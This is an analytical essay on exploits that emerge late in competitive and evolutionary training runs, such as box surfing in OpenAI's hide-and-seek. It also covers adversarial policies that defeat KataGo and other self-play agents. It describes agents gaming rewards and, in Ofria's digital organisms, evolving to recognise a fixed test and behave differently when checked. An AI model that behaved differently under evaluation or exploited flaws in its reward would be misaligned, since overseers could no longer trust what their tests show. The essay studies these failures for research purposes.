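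In the second variant, the seekers score by collecting food and the hiders lose what the seekers gain. The team hoped for a large fort around the food. Instead, after 70 billion samples, the hiders began to push the seekers into a corner while they were frozen during the preparation phase, and walled them in with elongated boxes. Baker and colleagues call the behaviour "completely surprising". Like box surfing, it fits the definition of an exploit, because the designers froze the seekers to give the hiders time to build and did not mean them to be pushed around. If a sample is one time step of one game, 70 billion samples are about 350 million games of 200 steps, close to the figure for box surfing.

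The team then changed a penalty hiders received for coming too close to the outer wall. It had originally applied only after the preparation phase.

| Penalty near the wall | Samples until hiders trap the seekers |
|---|---|
| None | 35 billion |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion |
| Throughout the episode | 140 billion |

The exploit appeared under all three rules, but the time it took varied by a factor of four. When the penalty applied throughout, the hiders even learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers with a long box. A designer who tested only the last version and stopped after 100 billion samples would have concluded that the penalty worked. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the incentive, because pushing with a box is also harder to learn than pushing directly.

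### Independent re-implementations

None of the teams below that re-implemented the game reports training agents that learned box surfing. Such a result would strengthen the evidence for it.

Mei and colleagues came closest to repeating OpenAI's run, using the same environment and settings, but they stopped once the agents learned ramp defence. Their agents reached that stage three times as fast as OpenAI's when ordinary processors ran the policy, and up to five times as fast with graphics processors (GPUs). If the larger speed-up had continued, 380 million episodes' worth of progress would have taken about 20 hours instead of the 98 estimated for OpenAI. Doubling the size of the playground nearly doubled the time to reach ramp defence on the same hardware.

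Mei and colleagues also write that the sequence of behaviours requires an extremely large batch, such as 320,000 interaction steps. That equals 32,000 chunks of ten steps, the smaller of the two batch sizes known to work for OpenAI. The other training systems Mei's team tried could not handle data on that scale and did not reproduce the reported results.

Some versions of the game give seekers little or no opportunity to surf. OpenAI also had a simpler arena with one room in a corner, two boxes and one ramp that nobody could lock. The hiders there pulled the ramp into the room and blocked the doors with the boxes, so the seekers had no ramp from which to mount a box. The agents went through only the first four stages. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) uses a similar arena with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp,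 and describes the same four stages. The hiders presumably need the only box to close the room. The absence of surfing in these arenas is therefore weak evidence about whether it would appear again in the full game.

*Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) differs from the original more than its title suggests. It adds drone-like flight, trains hiders and seekers with different algorithms, and uses a planned curriculum of tasks. Seekers that can fly over walls have no reason to learn box surfing.

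The most promising version runs on Madrona, an open-source game engine that simulates thousands of games at once on a GPU. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rebuilt hide-and-seek in Madrona with three hiders and two seekers, and measured over 1.9 million environment steps per second on one GPU (*An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*). Based on this speed and preliminary training experiments, they project that one GPU could run the 115 billion steps needed for the whole sequence of strategies in about a day and a half.

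This is a projection, not a replication. Shacklett and colleagues measured how fast the simulator runs and took the number of steps from OpenAI's paper. (They mention seven phases of tool use, where OpenAI reported six stages of strategy.) At 240 steps per episode, 115 billion steps is about 479 million episodes, close to the length of the original run. Their version also uses different physics algorithms from OpenAI's, so its agents might surf, fail to surf, or find some other fault that MuJoCo doesn't have.

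The pretrained agents in *AgentGarten* are mainly evidence about the missing skill. When one seeker's first leap from a ramp fell short, it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. An agent that can work out why an attempt failed like this doesn't have to wait for a lucky sequence of random movements. But the milestones reported for those agents end with ramp use, so the hiders had not yet given the seekers a reason to surf on boxes.

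The evidence for box surfing comes from OpenAI's own runs, and it appeared in more than one of them. The main run, the two reduced versions with random walls, and the version with separate networks all reached six stages. Box surfing is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of a single run, though all of these runs used the same team's code and the same physics engine.

### What the timing rules out

About 65 per cent of the wait for box surfing came after the seekers could climb and the hiders had closed the easier route, even using the later of the two published figures for ramp defence, 132.3 million episodes. A complete lack of climbing skill, or of any incentive to surf, can therefore explain only the earlier part of the wait.

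Chance search is therefore the leading explanation for the rest. Baker and colleagues similarly attribute the amount of experience that all six stages required to a reward that is not directly aligned with the resulting behaviour. Seekers got points for seeing hiders, but none for moving a box to a ramp or standing on the box.

The seekers may still have lacked part of the skill, however. Placing a box against a locked ramp differs from placing a ramp against a wall. Seekers may also have become worse at climbing once the ramps were locked and climbing seldom helped them. The team's tests show that the agents could lose an ability. In the first stage, they were very good at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight, but in later stages they no longer were. Performance on a navigation and memory task rose steadily through all six stages, which suggests that the agents spent some of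 the delay learning general skills that the stage names don't reflect.

The seekers' incentive to surf may also have been incomplete. Baker and colleagues report that small teams of hiders often lacked the time to lock every box, even after they had learned surf defence. If these teams also left at least one ramp unlocked in many games at 110 million episodes, the seekers still had an easier way in, and surfing would have become worthwhile only as ramp defence improved.

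Differences between training runs would help to distinguish two ways the seekers could have found box surfing by chance. If they needed only one lucky surf, the time before surfing appeared should vary enormously between runs. With an average wait of 270 million episodes, the shortest of three waits would average 90 million and the longest 495 million. If the seekers instead learned a little from each of hundreds of surfs, the three runs should be much more alike. The paper plots the runs separately but gives a single count for surfing, and three runs are too few to be conclusive.

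### An experiment to separate the causes

A direct test would start from saved agents at the ramp-defence stage. The experimenter would choose hiders that lock both ramps in every game and leave some boxes loose, freeze their policy, and train only the seekers. The seekers would then have the full incentive to surf in every game. The experimenter would count the episodes until seekers surf in, say, half of the games.

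Four conditions would be enough:

- Seekers that can already climb start from ordinary positions. If they learn to surf within a few million episodes, incomplete ramp defence probably caused most of the original delay. If they still need hundreds of millions, it did not.
- Seekers from the fort-building stage, which cannot climb yet, face the same hiders. The extra time they need measures the missing skill. They may never surf, because no loose ramp is left to teach them climbing.
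- Seekers that can climb start with a loose box already beside a locked ramp in some of the games. A large drop in the time needed would point to chance search.
- Seekers that can climb face hiders that lock the ramps in only half of the games. Comparing them with the first group measures the effect of a weaker incentive.

*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* provides a precedent for the set-up. In one task, a single seeker learns to use a ramp against a hider with a fixed policy, and the method favours starting positions with the ramp next to the wall and the agents next to the ramp. Testing surfing would require a box beside a locked ramp instead.

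The experiment would now take a modest amount of compute. A run of 270 million episodes takes about 65 billion steps, or roughly 20 hours on one GPU at the speed Shacklett and colleagues project. Ten runs of each condition would take one GPU about five weeks. Before starting, the experimenter should place a seeker on a box by hand, make the seeker grab the box and move, and check that the box travels with it in the new engine.

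The program should also record every episode in which a seeker moves a box while standing on it. That would show whether seekers first surf shortly before the behaviour becomes common, or surf occasionally for a long time without learning from it.

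## Late surprises in other competitive training runs

One experiment cannot show whether late exploits are common in competitive training or whether OpenAI's simulator was unusual. Other cases would help, provided that they resemble box surfing in the ways that matter. A comparable case should pass four tests:

- Several agents learn together, so that one agent's progress changes the problem the others face.
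- Training continues long after the agents have learned to play the basic game.
- The environment looks sound for much of that time.
- The agents then adopt a behaviour that the designers did not intend.

The tests for soundness and lateness depend on dates, which are often missing. People who write up a surprising behaviour usually describe what the agents did, but may not mention when it began or how the agents played before.

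### The food protection game

The closest match is the same team's variant of hide-and-seek in which OpenAI hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food, but they trapped the seekers in a corner instead. The appendix to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes an empty arena surrounded by walls, with three hiders, two seekers, seven elongated boxes and 50 food pellets spread over a large central square. Hiders earned nothing for staying out of sight. When a seeker took a pellet, it disappeared for good, every seeker gained 3 points and every hider lost 3, so the whole food supply was worth 150 points to each player.

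Each game lasted 200 steps. Only the hiders could move in the first 100. Only the seekers could move in the last 60, when they collected the food, so whatever the hiders had built had to hold without their help. Hiders lost one point for coming too close to the outer wall, a penalty meant to keep them near the food.

Setting the trap took all three hiders. Two pushed the motionless seekers while the third followed at a distance. Once the seekers were in the corner, the third hider quickly fetched a box and placed it so that its teammates could still get out. The hiders also learned to use two boxes, which stopped the seekers from escaping.

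A rough calculation suggests why the fort never appeared. In the earlier variant with moving food, hiders with eight elongated boxes learned to enclose a square whose sides were a fifth as long as the arena's, but not one whose sides were a quarter as long. In the food protection game, the sides of the food square were two thirds as long as the arena's. If the boxes and arenas were of similar size in both games, the largest fort the hiders had managed would have covered

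(1/5)² ÷ (2/3)² = 0.09

or 9 per cent of the food area. That is four or five pellets, worth 12 to 15 points. A trap that held would save all 150. It also needed fewer boxes, because the walls of the arena already formed two of its sides. The designers were hoping for a strategy that paid about a tenth as much as the exploit.

Removing the wall penalty halved the time before the trap appeared, and applying it throughout the game doubled that time, but neither change prevented the trap. Under the penalty, a hider lost reward for standing near the wall but not for pushing a seeker there. Without the penalty, one hider stayed in the corner with the seekers. Making the seekers immovable during the preparation phase would have dealt with the cause.

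The run was certainly long. The earlier estimate of 350 million games assumes that a sample is one time step of a whole game. If the team counted each of the five agents separately, the figure falls to 70 million, or 35 million without the wall penalty. Even 35 million is more than the 25 million episodes hiders needed to learn to build forts in the main game.

The paper doesn't describe how the agents played before they found the trap, so it is less clear whether the environment looked sound until then. It does report that forts never appeared. Someone watching the run would probably have thought the experiment wasn't working, and a team with a smaller budget might have abandoned it as a poor design without learning about the exploit.

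The same trap may have been possible in hide-and-seek, where the seekers also cannot move during the preparation phase. If hiders could push them in this game too, the final environment still contained a latent exploit when the run ended, after nearly 500 million episodes in which the agents never made the trap one of their main strategies. The hiders had less need of it, since an ordinary fort already kept them out of sight.

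### Evolved players and creatures

Several often-cited possible examples come from digital evolution, in which a program creates a population of solutions, scores them, copies the better ones with random changes and repeats the process for many generations. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) published 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Because they chose the stories for being surprising, the collection provides examples but can't be used to estimate how often such surprises occur.

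According to one story, students in a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament for programs that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. Most entries were conventional search programs, but one was an evolved neural network. It often won by opening with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

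The network could output such distant squares because its output passed through an exponential function, which turns an input of 5 into about 148 and an input of 14 into about 1.2 million. An opponent that stored every square of a board 1.2 million squares wide would need room for 1.4 trillion of them, far more than a computer of 1997 could hold. A fairly small change in the network was therefore enough to turn a normal move into a winning one, and the reward came in the same game. Neither fact suggests that the exploit took long to emerge, and Lehman and colleagues give no generation count. The case also fails the first test, because most of the opponents did not learn.

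A better-known example is *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), in which Karl Sims evolved creatures made of blocks, some to swim, walk or jump and others to compete for a green cube. On his page, Sims mentions outtakes with "unexpected methods of cheating", but doesn't say which runs they came from.

Lehman and colleagues describe several of the tricks, and all of them come from tasks that a creature performed alone. Swimmers twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water. The simulator used Euler's method, which assumes that speed stays constant within each time step. For a part that swings back and forth, this multiplies the energy at every step by

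1 + (ωh)²

where ω is the angular frequency of the swing and h is the length of the step. If ωh is 0.01, the gain is a hundredth of one per cent and hardly matters. If ωh is 0.3, the energy grows by 9 per cent per step. A simulator that works well for ordinary swimming can therefore give a twitching creature a great deal of free energy. Jumping creatures found a different fault. They knocked two corners of their own bodies together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air.

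The competing creatures had fewer opportunities of this kind. When Sims rewarded creatures for average speed over the ground, they had grown tall and fallen over. In the contest for the cube, he let each body settle under gravity before the start and made taller creatures begin further away. A typical run had a population of 300 and lasted about 100 generations, with each creature competing roughly once per generation, which makes some 30,000 contests. The rivals pushed each other away from the cube, covered it up or carried it off, all of which the contest was meant to encourage. Sims's work includes both competition and exploits, but nothing shows that they occurred in the same runs.

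Charles Ofria's digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, fit the tests for soundness and lateness much better. To study how they cope with harmful mutations, Ofria needed to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

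At first the copying rates stayed constant, as Ofria had intended, but later they began to rise. He had always given the organisms the same inputs in the test environment. The organisms had evolved to recognise these inputs and stop copying themselves, so the test no longer detected the faster ones.

He then varied the test inputs as they varied in the normal environment. The organisms responded by only sometimes performing the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performs such a task with probability p escapes detection with probability 1 − p. The chance that it escapes detection and then performs the task at its next opportunity is p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is one half. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

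For a while, the constant rates looked like evidence that the test worked, as happens when an exploit emerges late in a run. But the organisms were adapting to a test that stayed fixed except when Ofria changed it in response, rather than to rivals that answered their moves. Lehman and colleagues do not say how many generations passed before the rates rose.

In Sara Mitri's experiments, small wheeled robots competed as they evolved to find food and avoid poison, which looked alike from a distance. Each robot had a blue light. In some experiments, robots came to treat blue as a sign of food, and competing robots then evolved to shine blue at the poison. As with box surfing, this behaviour helped only after the other side had adopted an earlier strategy, because a false signal works only if rivals trust it. In other experiments, the robots lit up at the food but drove behind it, where rivals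 could not see the light. The researchers had expected them to leave the light off instead. These results were surprises rather than exploits, because the robots used their lights and wheels as the designers had intended.

An exploit can also appear very early. Robert Feldt expected evolution to need many generations to design a controller that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed in memory, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Like the distant move in five-in-a-row, this exploit needed one extreme output instead of a sequence of skilled actions, so evolution could find it quickly.

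### Wrestlers and taxpayers

Two other projects trained several agents together with the same kind of algorithm as OpenAI's hide-and-seek team. The first, *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), came from OpenAI two years before the hide-and-seek work. It set up four contests between pairs of simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics engine: a race to opposite goals, a blocking game, sumo wrestling and a penalty shoot-out. Some agents had humanoid bodies and others had four legs. The humanoid wrestlers learned some surprising but legitimate tactics. They knocked opponents over with their heads, and one stepped aside at the edge of the ring when its opponent charged.

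Bansal and colleagues report an unintended way of collecting reward, but no exploit of the physics engine. Untrained agents hardly ever win by accident, so the team gave them small rewards at every step for basic skills during the first 10 to 15 per cent of training. When the team kept these rewards for the whole run as a comparison, the kicker in the shoot-out learned to carry the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it.

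The formula for the extra reward explains why the kicker carried the ball instead of kicking it. The kicker gets its usual reward for walking, minus its distance from the ball and the ball's distance from the goal line. Carrying the ball moves it toward the goal line while keeping it close to the kicker, but a kick temporarily puts it farther from the kicker. A defender from the normal training easily beat the ball carrier. The sumo agents, whose extra reward fell as they moved away from the centre of the ring, learned to stand up and walk to the middle.

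Agents received the reward behind this exploit from the start, and each step towards the behaviour increased it slightly. There is no reason to expect a long delay, and Bansal and colleagues do not report when the exploit appeared. They also found that agents trained for a very long time adapted too closely to their usual opponent and did badly against others. This problem does appear late, but it concerns the robustness of the policy. An agent can have a weakness that its training partner never attacks, even in a sound environment.

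The other project, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), trained agents in a simulated economy to gather wood and stone, trade with one another and build houses, while another learner, the planner, set their tax rates. Each game lasted 1,000 steps and contained ten tax periods. The planner announced new rates at the start of each period, and the system divided the revenue equally among the agents at the end of the period.

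The agents learned to alternate between high and low incomes from period to period, which reduced their average tax. This works if the rate falls as income rises, and the planner's schedule mixed rising and falling rates. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent pays 40 per cent on the first 160 coins in a period and 20 per cent on the rest. It earns 300 coins over two periods:

steady income: 2 × (0.4 × 150) = 120 coins of tax

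all in one period: (0.4 × 160) + (0.2 × 140) = 92 coins of tax

If the two rates were swapped, the tax would be 60 coins on the steady income and 88 on the uneven one. The loophole therefore depends on the rates, which keep changing because the planner is also learning. The flaw behind box surfing was in the simulator from the first game, but a tax loophole can open in the middle of a run, so an exploit could appear late even if agents found it soon after it became possible.

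Zheng's team first trained the agents without taxes. The team introduced taxes in a second phase of 400 million samples and raised the cap on tax rates from 10 to 100 per cent over the first 54 million, so the incentive to shift income was weak at the start of that phase. Their example of tax gaming comes from after the planner's policy had converged, so readers can't tell from it whether the agents started at 60 million samples or at 390 million.

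It is also debatable whether the behaviour was unintended, since the designers wanted agents that respond to taxes, and real people shift income between tax years. The behaviour did limited damage, as the planner still scored 16 per cent higher than the next best tax system on a combined measure of equality and productivity.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Several learners | Length | Environment looked sound | Unintended behaviour adopted late |
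|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box surfing | yes | 91 billion time steps before it appeared | uncertain, because the ramp exploits have no dates | yes |
| Food protection game | yes | 70 billion samples before the trap | no record | yes |
| Ofria's digital organisms | a population facing a fixed test | no figure | yes | yes |
| Five-in-a-row player | one, mostly against fixed programs | no figure | no record | unintended, but no date |
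| Sims's competing creatures | yes | about 100 generations | no record | the known exploits come from solo tasks |
| Mitri's robots | yes | "many generations" | no fault reported | surprising, but not an exploit |
| Sumo and the related contests | yes | about 2.5 billion samples | no fault reported | ball carrying in a comparison run, no date |
| The AI Economist | yes | 400 million samples | unclear | tax gaming, with no starting date |

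None of the other cases clearly passes all four tests. The food protection game comes closest and is the only one with a figure for when the behaviour appeared. It is not independent evidence, because the same people built it with the same tools and the same frozen seekers. It shows that OpenAI's project had another late surprise besides box surfing, but it is little evidence about other teams' simulators.

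Ofria's work with digital organisms was independent of OpenAI, and it documents the misleading calm before an exploit better than the hide-and-seek work does. It also suggests that a late exploit doesn't require an autocurriculum, since a population under steady selection pressure can take a long time to find a way past an obstacle that never changes.

### Long runs without a reported exploit

The frequency of late exploits depends equally on the runs that had none, and OpenAI's own variants include some. In the game with moving food, the hiders built the large fort the designers wanted after 45 billion samples, and the paper mentions no exploit. That run was longer than the 35 billion samples hiders took to find the trap in the game with no wall penalty. Both games had three hiders, two seekers and a good supply of elongated boxes.

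The arena with moving food had no outer walls and therefore no corners, which may explain the result. To trap the seekers, the hiders would have had to gather them in the open and close off every side. The hiders were also rewarded for both staying hidden and eating, so the fort already earned them a good reward. In another variant, where the food stayed in place, the agents went through the same first four stages as in the main game. The hiders ate more once they could build forts, stopped improving when seekers learned to use ramps, and ate more again after learning ramp defence. The paper describes no exploit in this variant either.

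Bansal and colleagues' contests are weaker evidence of a sound environment, because the training runs were much shorter. The team compared wrestlers using 30 saved versions, taken every 100 rounds after the first 3,000. That implies about 6,000 rounds of 409,600 samples each, or 2.5 billion samples. Box surfing emerged after 380 million episodes of 240 steps, or 91 billion steps. If the wrestlers' environment had contained an exploit that took equally long to find, training would have ended less than 3 per cent of the way to finding it.

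The wrestlers also had fewer exploits available to them. They moved by turning their joints and pushing against the ground, so they could not have used the force that let seekers move a box while standing on it, and they had no boxes or ramps to combine. The absence of exploits in such an environment is weak evidence about environments with many movable objects.

The count should also include the largest self-play projects. Baker and colleagues name the programs for Go, Dota, Capture the Flag and StarCraft among the predecessors of their work. Each would need the same check of how long the agents trained, what they did during training, and whether anyone changed the game as a result. Playing strength isn't enough to tell, since an agent can play extremely well with or without exploiting a software fault.

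Go, Dota and StarCraft also differ from hide-and-seek in that many people had played them before any program learned them by self-play, and players are good at finding faults in a game. Hide-and-seek ran in a world that OpenAI had only just built. We might therefore expect fewer undiscovered exploits in the established games, and a low rate of exploits in those games would not carry over to a new simulator.

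Human play does not find every bug, though. Lehman and colleagues report that a program evolved to play the Atari game *Q\*bert* found a way of finishing the first level that made the platforms blink and the score climb indefinitely. This exploit raised the best known score for a program from around 24,000 to nearly a million. People had been playing the game for decades, but its original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

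A count based on published papers could also miss exploits that a team fixed before its final run. The hide-and-seek paper describes a penalty for leaving the play area, but readers know what hiders did without the penalty only because OpenAI reported it. Development logs would give a better estimate of the rate if they recorded the length of each run and every change to the environment.

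## Weaknesses that long self-play did not find

A trained agent can have weaknesses even if the game has no undiscovered faults. Policy robustness, an agent's ability to keep performing well against opponents who look for its weaknesses, is separate from environment soundness. In stage six, for example, the hiders were robust against box surfing even though the environment still allowed it.

Both properties can look settled during a long run. In self-play, an agent loses no reward for a weakness that none of its own versions attacks. The weakness may appear only when someone searches in a different way.

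### Training an opponent to beat one agent

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, searched for weaknesses in the wrestlers, blockers and penalty kickers that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. They froze one agent, the victim, so that it no longer learned, and trained a new opponent whose only task was to beat it. The result is an adversarial policy, a strategy built to make one particular opponent play badly.

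Freezing the victim turns a game between two learners into a problem for one. Let T(s, a, b) give the next state of the world when the attacker does a and the victim does b in state s. Once the victim's policy π is fixed, the attacker faces

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from π(s)

Training the attackers is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the victim is part of the environment. The attackers could observe the victim's actions but not its network weights, and they received a reward only at the end of each game. They trained for 20 million time steps, 1.5 to 3 per cent of the 680 to 1,360 million used to train the victims.

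In one contest, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of games. The adversarial blocker never stood up and fell to the ground in a contorted position, yet it won 86 per cent.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the fallen body was physically in the way by replacing the runner's observation of its opponent's position with a constant value. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99 per cent of games, although it lost 78 per cent of games to the ordinary blocker. The adversary had therefore won by affecting what the runner observed. Unusual behaviour alone didn't explain its wins, since opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of games in this contest.

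The method had less success in sumo, where a wrestler that falls loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of games, less than the best ordinary opponents did.

Training a victim further against an adversary protected it from that adversary, but when the team repeated the attack, it found a new adversary, which won by physically obstructing the victim. These victims were mediocre players by human standards, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. To test that explanation, researchers needed a victim that played better than people.

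### The attack on KataGo

KataGo, a free Go program by David Wu, is one example. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who will win. Before each move, the program also searches ahead through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked a version that had trained by self-play for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU.

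The attacker started with random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies using KataGo's own network, which it could query without seeing the weights. The team started it against early, weaker versions because the untrained attacker would have lost every game against the full program. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, the team matched it against a stronger version or let KataGo search further.

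Training the first attacker took 20.4 GPU days, or 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass, so the attacker then passed too, while it was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues added a patch that stopped KataGo from passing while doing so could still affect the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched KataGo.

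They repeated the procedure against the patched program and got a much stronger attacker. Training it took 2,223 GPU days, about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. In the tests below, the attacker used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Pass patch | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | no | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
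| 4,096 | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | no | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | no | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. More search helped, but KataGo still lost most games at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The last two rows are less precise because they cover only 50 games each. Their 95 per cent ranges are roughly 69 to 90 and 58 to 83 per cent, so the difference between them could be chance.

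The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A training process that selects players only for general strength would discard the attacker.

### The ring on the board

A player captures a connected group of stones in Go by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker places a small group where KataGo will surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it, and KataGo loses so many stones that the capture decides the game. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

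To find where the network makes the mistake, Wang and colleagues compared how it processed positions that differed only in whether a single stone closed the ring. The network processed both similarly through layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels responded very differently. Later training against the attack changed the same channels. The comparison locates the weakness but doesn't explain why the network learned it.

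People can carry out the attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's games. The project's *Human games* page lists 14 wins in 15 games against a top KataGo bot on the online server KGS, and 6 wins in 9 against another program, Leela Zero, at 4,096 visits. Pelrine also beat the KGS bot after giving it nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

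Other players have since used the method against several more Go programs. The automated attacker transferred less well, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, perhaps because it chose moves based on KataGo's likely replies. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the ring before, even though a person can learn to do so from a few game records.

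### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. But after another 1,155 GPU days of training, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the ring.

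Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One of these ran for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained on a mixture of self-play and games against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo.

The other defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, judge whether a group is safe using a local test that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. With enough search, it reached the level of top human players.

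| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
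| Vision transformer | adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The attacker uses the delay to rescue a group that had seemed dead. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network's input includes which moves are forbidden. Training the attacker took 6 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo.

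The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker trained with less than 5 per cent of KataGo's training compute still beat it easily at 512 visits, but almost never at 4,096. The attacker from the last round did much better against deep search, but used 26 per cent as much compute as the victim. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the new ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65 to 27 per cent when KataGo searched 65,536 positions.

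Training against one known attack takes little compute, but finding new attacks takes much more. In the nine-round experiment, it took 18 times as much compute as defending. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that KataGo might become fully robust if researchers could generate a large enough variety of attacks with less compute. After nine rounds, the network still had not learned one defence that covered all the rings, which differed in size, location and the shape of the stones inside. These differences matter little to a human defender.

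A human win over KataGo in July 2026 is harder to interpret. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won the match 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes months of preparation and a decisive third game that he won through calm territorial play, which sounds like skilled ordinary Go. Pelrine's nine-stone result shows how much more a player can gain from a specific weakness, since he gave the handicap instead of receiving it.

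A month later, the Chinese champion Ke Jie claimed on a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by pretending to play badly, even when the program gets a nine-stone handicap. His account in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) is consistent with the ring attack, but it doesn't include a program version or any controlled games.

KataGo has also adopted a transformer network, which misreads fewer complicated fights, according to the Go analysis service AI Sensei. But a stronger network is not necessarily more robust, and Tseng's transformer lost to the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues' results for the May 2024 network are better evidence than the livestream or the announcement, but they don't show how the current network would do.

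### OpenAI Five against the public

OpenAI ran a less systematic search from 18 to 21 April 2019, when it let anyone play against its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, in an event called the Arena. Five had just beaten the world champions, OG, 2–0. OpenAI wrote that its earlier one-against-one bot could be exploited with clever strategies, and that it didn't know how far this was true of Five.

OpenAI Five won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4 per cent. The wins include 3,140 games that humans abandoned, according to Packt Hub. Of the games that people played to the end, it won 4,075 out of 4,117, or 99.0 per cent.

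Four teams account for at least 19 of the bot's 42 losses. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team won ten games and three others each won three in a row. ONE Esports reports that the ten wins were consecutive and that the team used split-pushing throughout, in which players attack along separate paths instead of gathering for a fight.

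Luck is a poor explanation for that ten-game streak. A team with a 1 per cent chance of winning each game would win ten in a row once in 10²⁰ attempts, and even an evenly matched team would do so once in 1,024. A team with an 80 per cent chance would do so about once in nine attempts. The team had probably found a strategy that reliably beat Five, although it may also have been unusually good at Dota.

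WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that OpenAI had switched off OpenAI Five's learning. Five therefore could not adapt between games, and a team that found a useful strategy could use it again in the next one. Split-pushing is a normal part of Dota, so the strategy exposed a weakness in Five rather than a fault in the game.

An agent's success in public play is only weak evidence that it has no such weaknesses. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game that beat the strongest human players and held the top of the public one-against-one ladder for two months. But KataGo had also withstood years of public play before its weakness was found. People on a ladder are trying to win games, and few of them train for thousands of games against one particular opponent.

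### What a settled run leaves unsearched

Game theory has a measure for what these attacks reveal. An agent's exploitability is the most that any opponent could gain against it:

exploitability(π) = max over all π′ of u(π′, π) − v

Here u(π′, π) is the average score of opponent π′ against π, and v is the score an opponent can guarantee against perfect play. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players alternate colours, v is one half. A win rate of 97.3 per cent then means that exploitability is at least 0.473. It could be higher, because a better attacker might exist.

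The maximum is taken over every possible opponent, while a self-play run tries only the opponents that its own training produces. When the run stops changing, training is no longer finding improvements against those opponents, but an opponent that training never reaches may still be able to make a large gain. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that nobody can exploit, but Wang and colleagues show that this guarantee did not hold for KataGo in practice.

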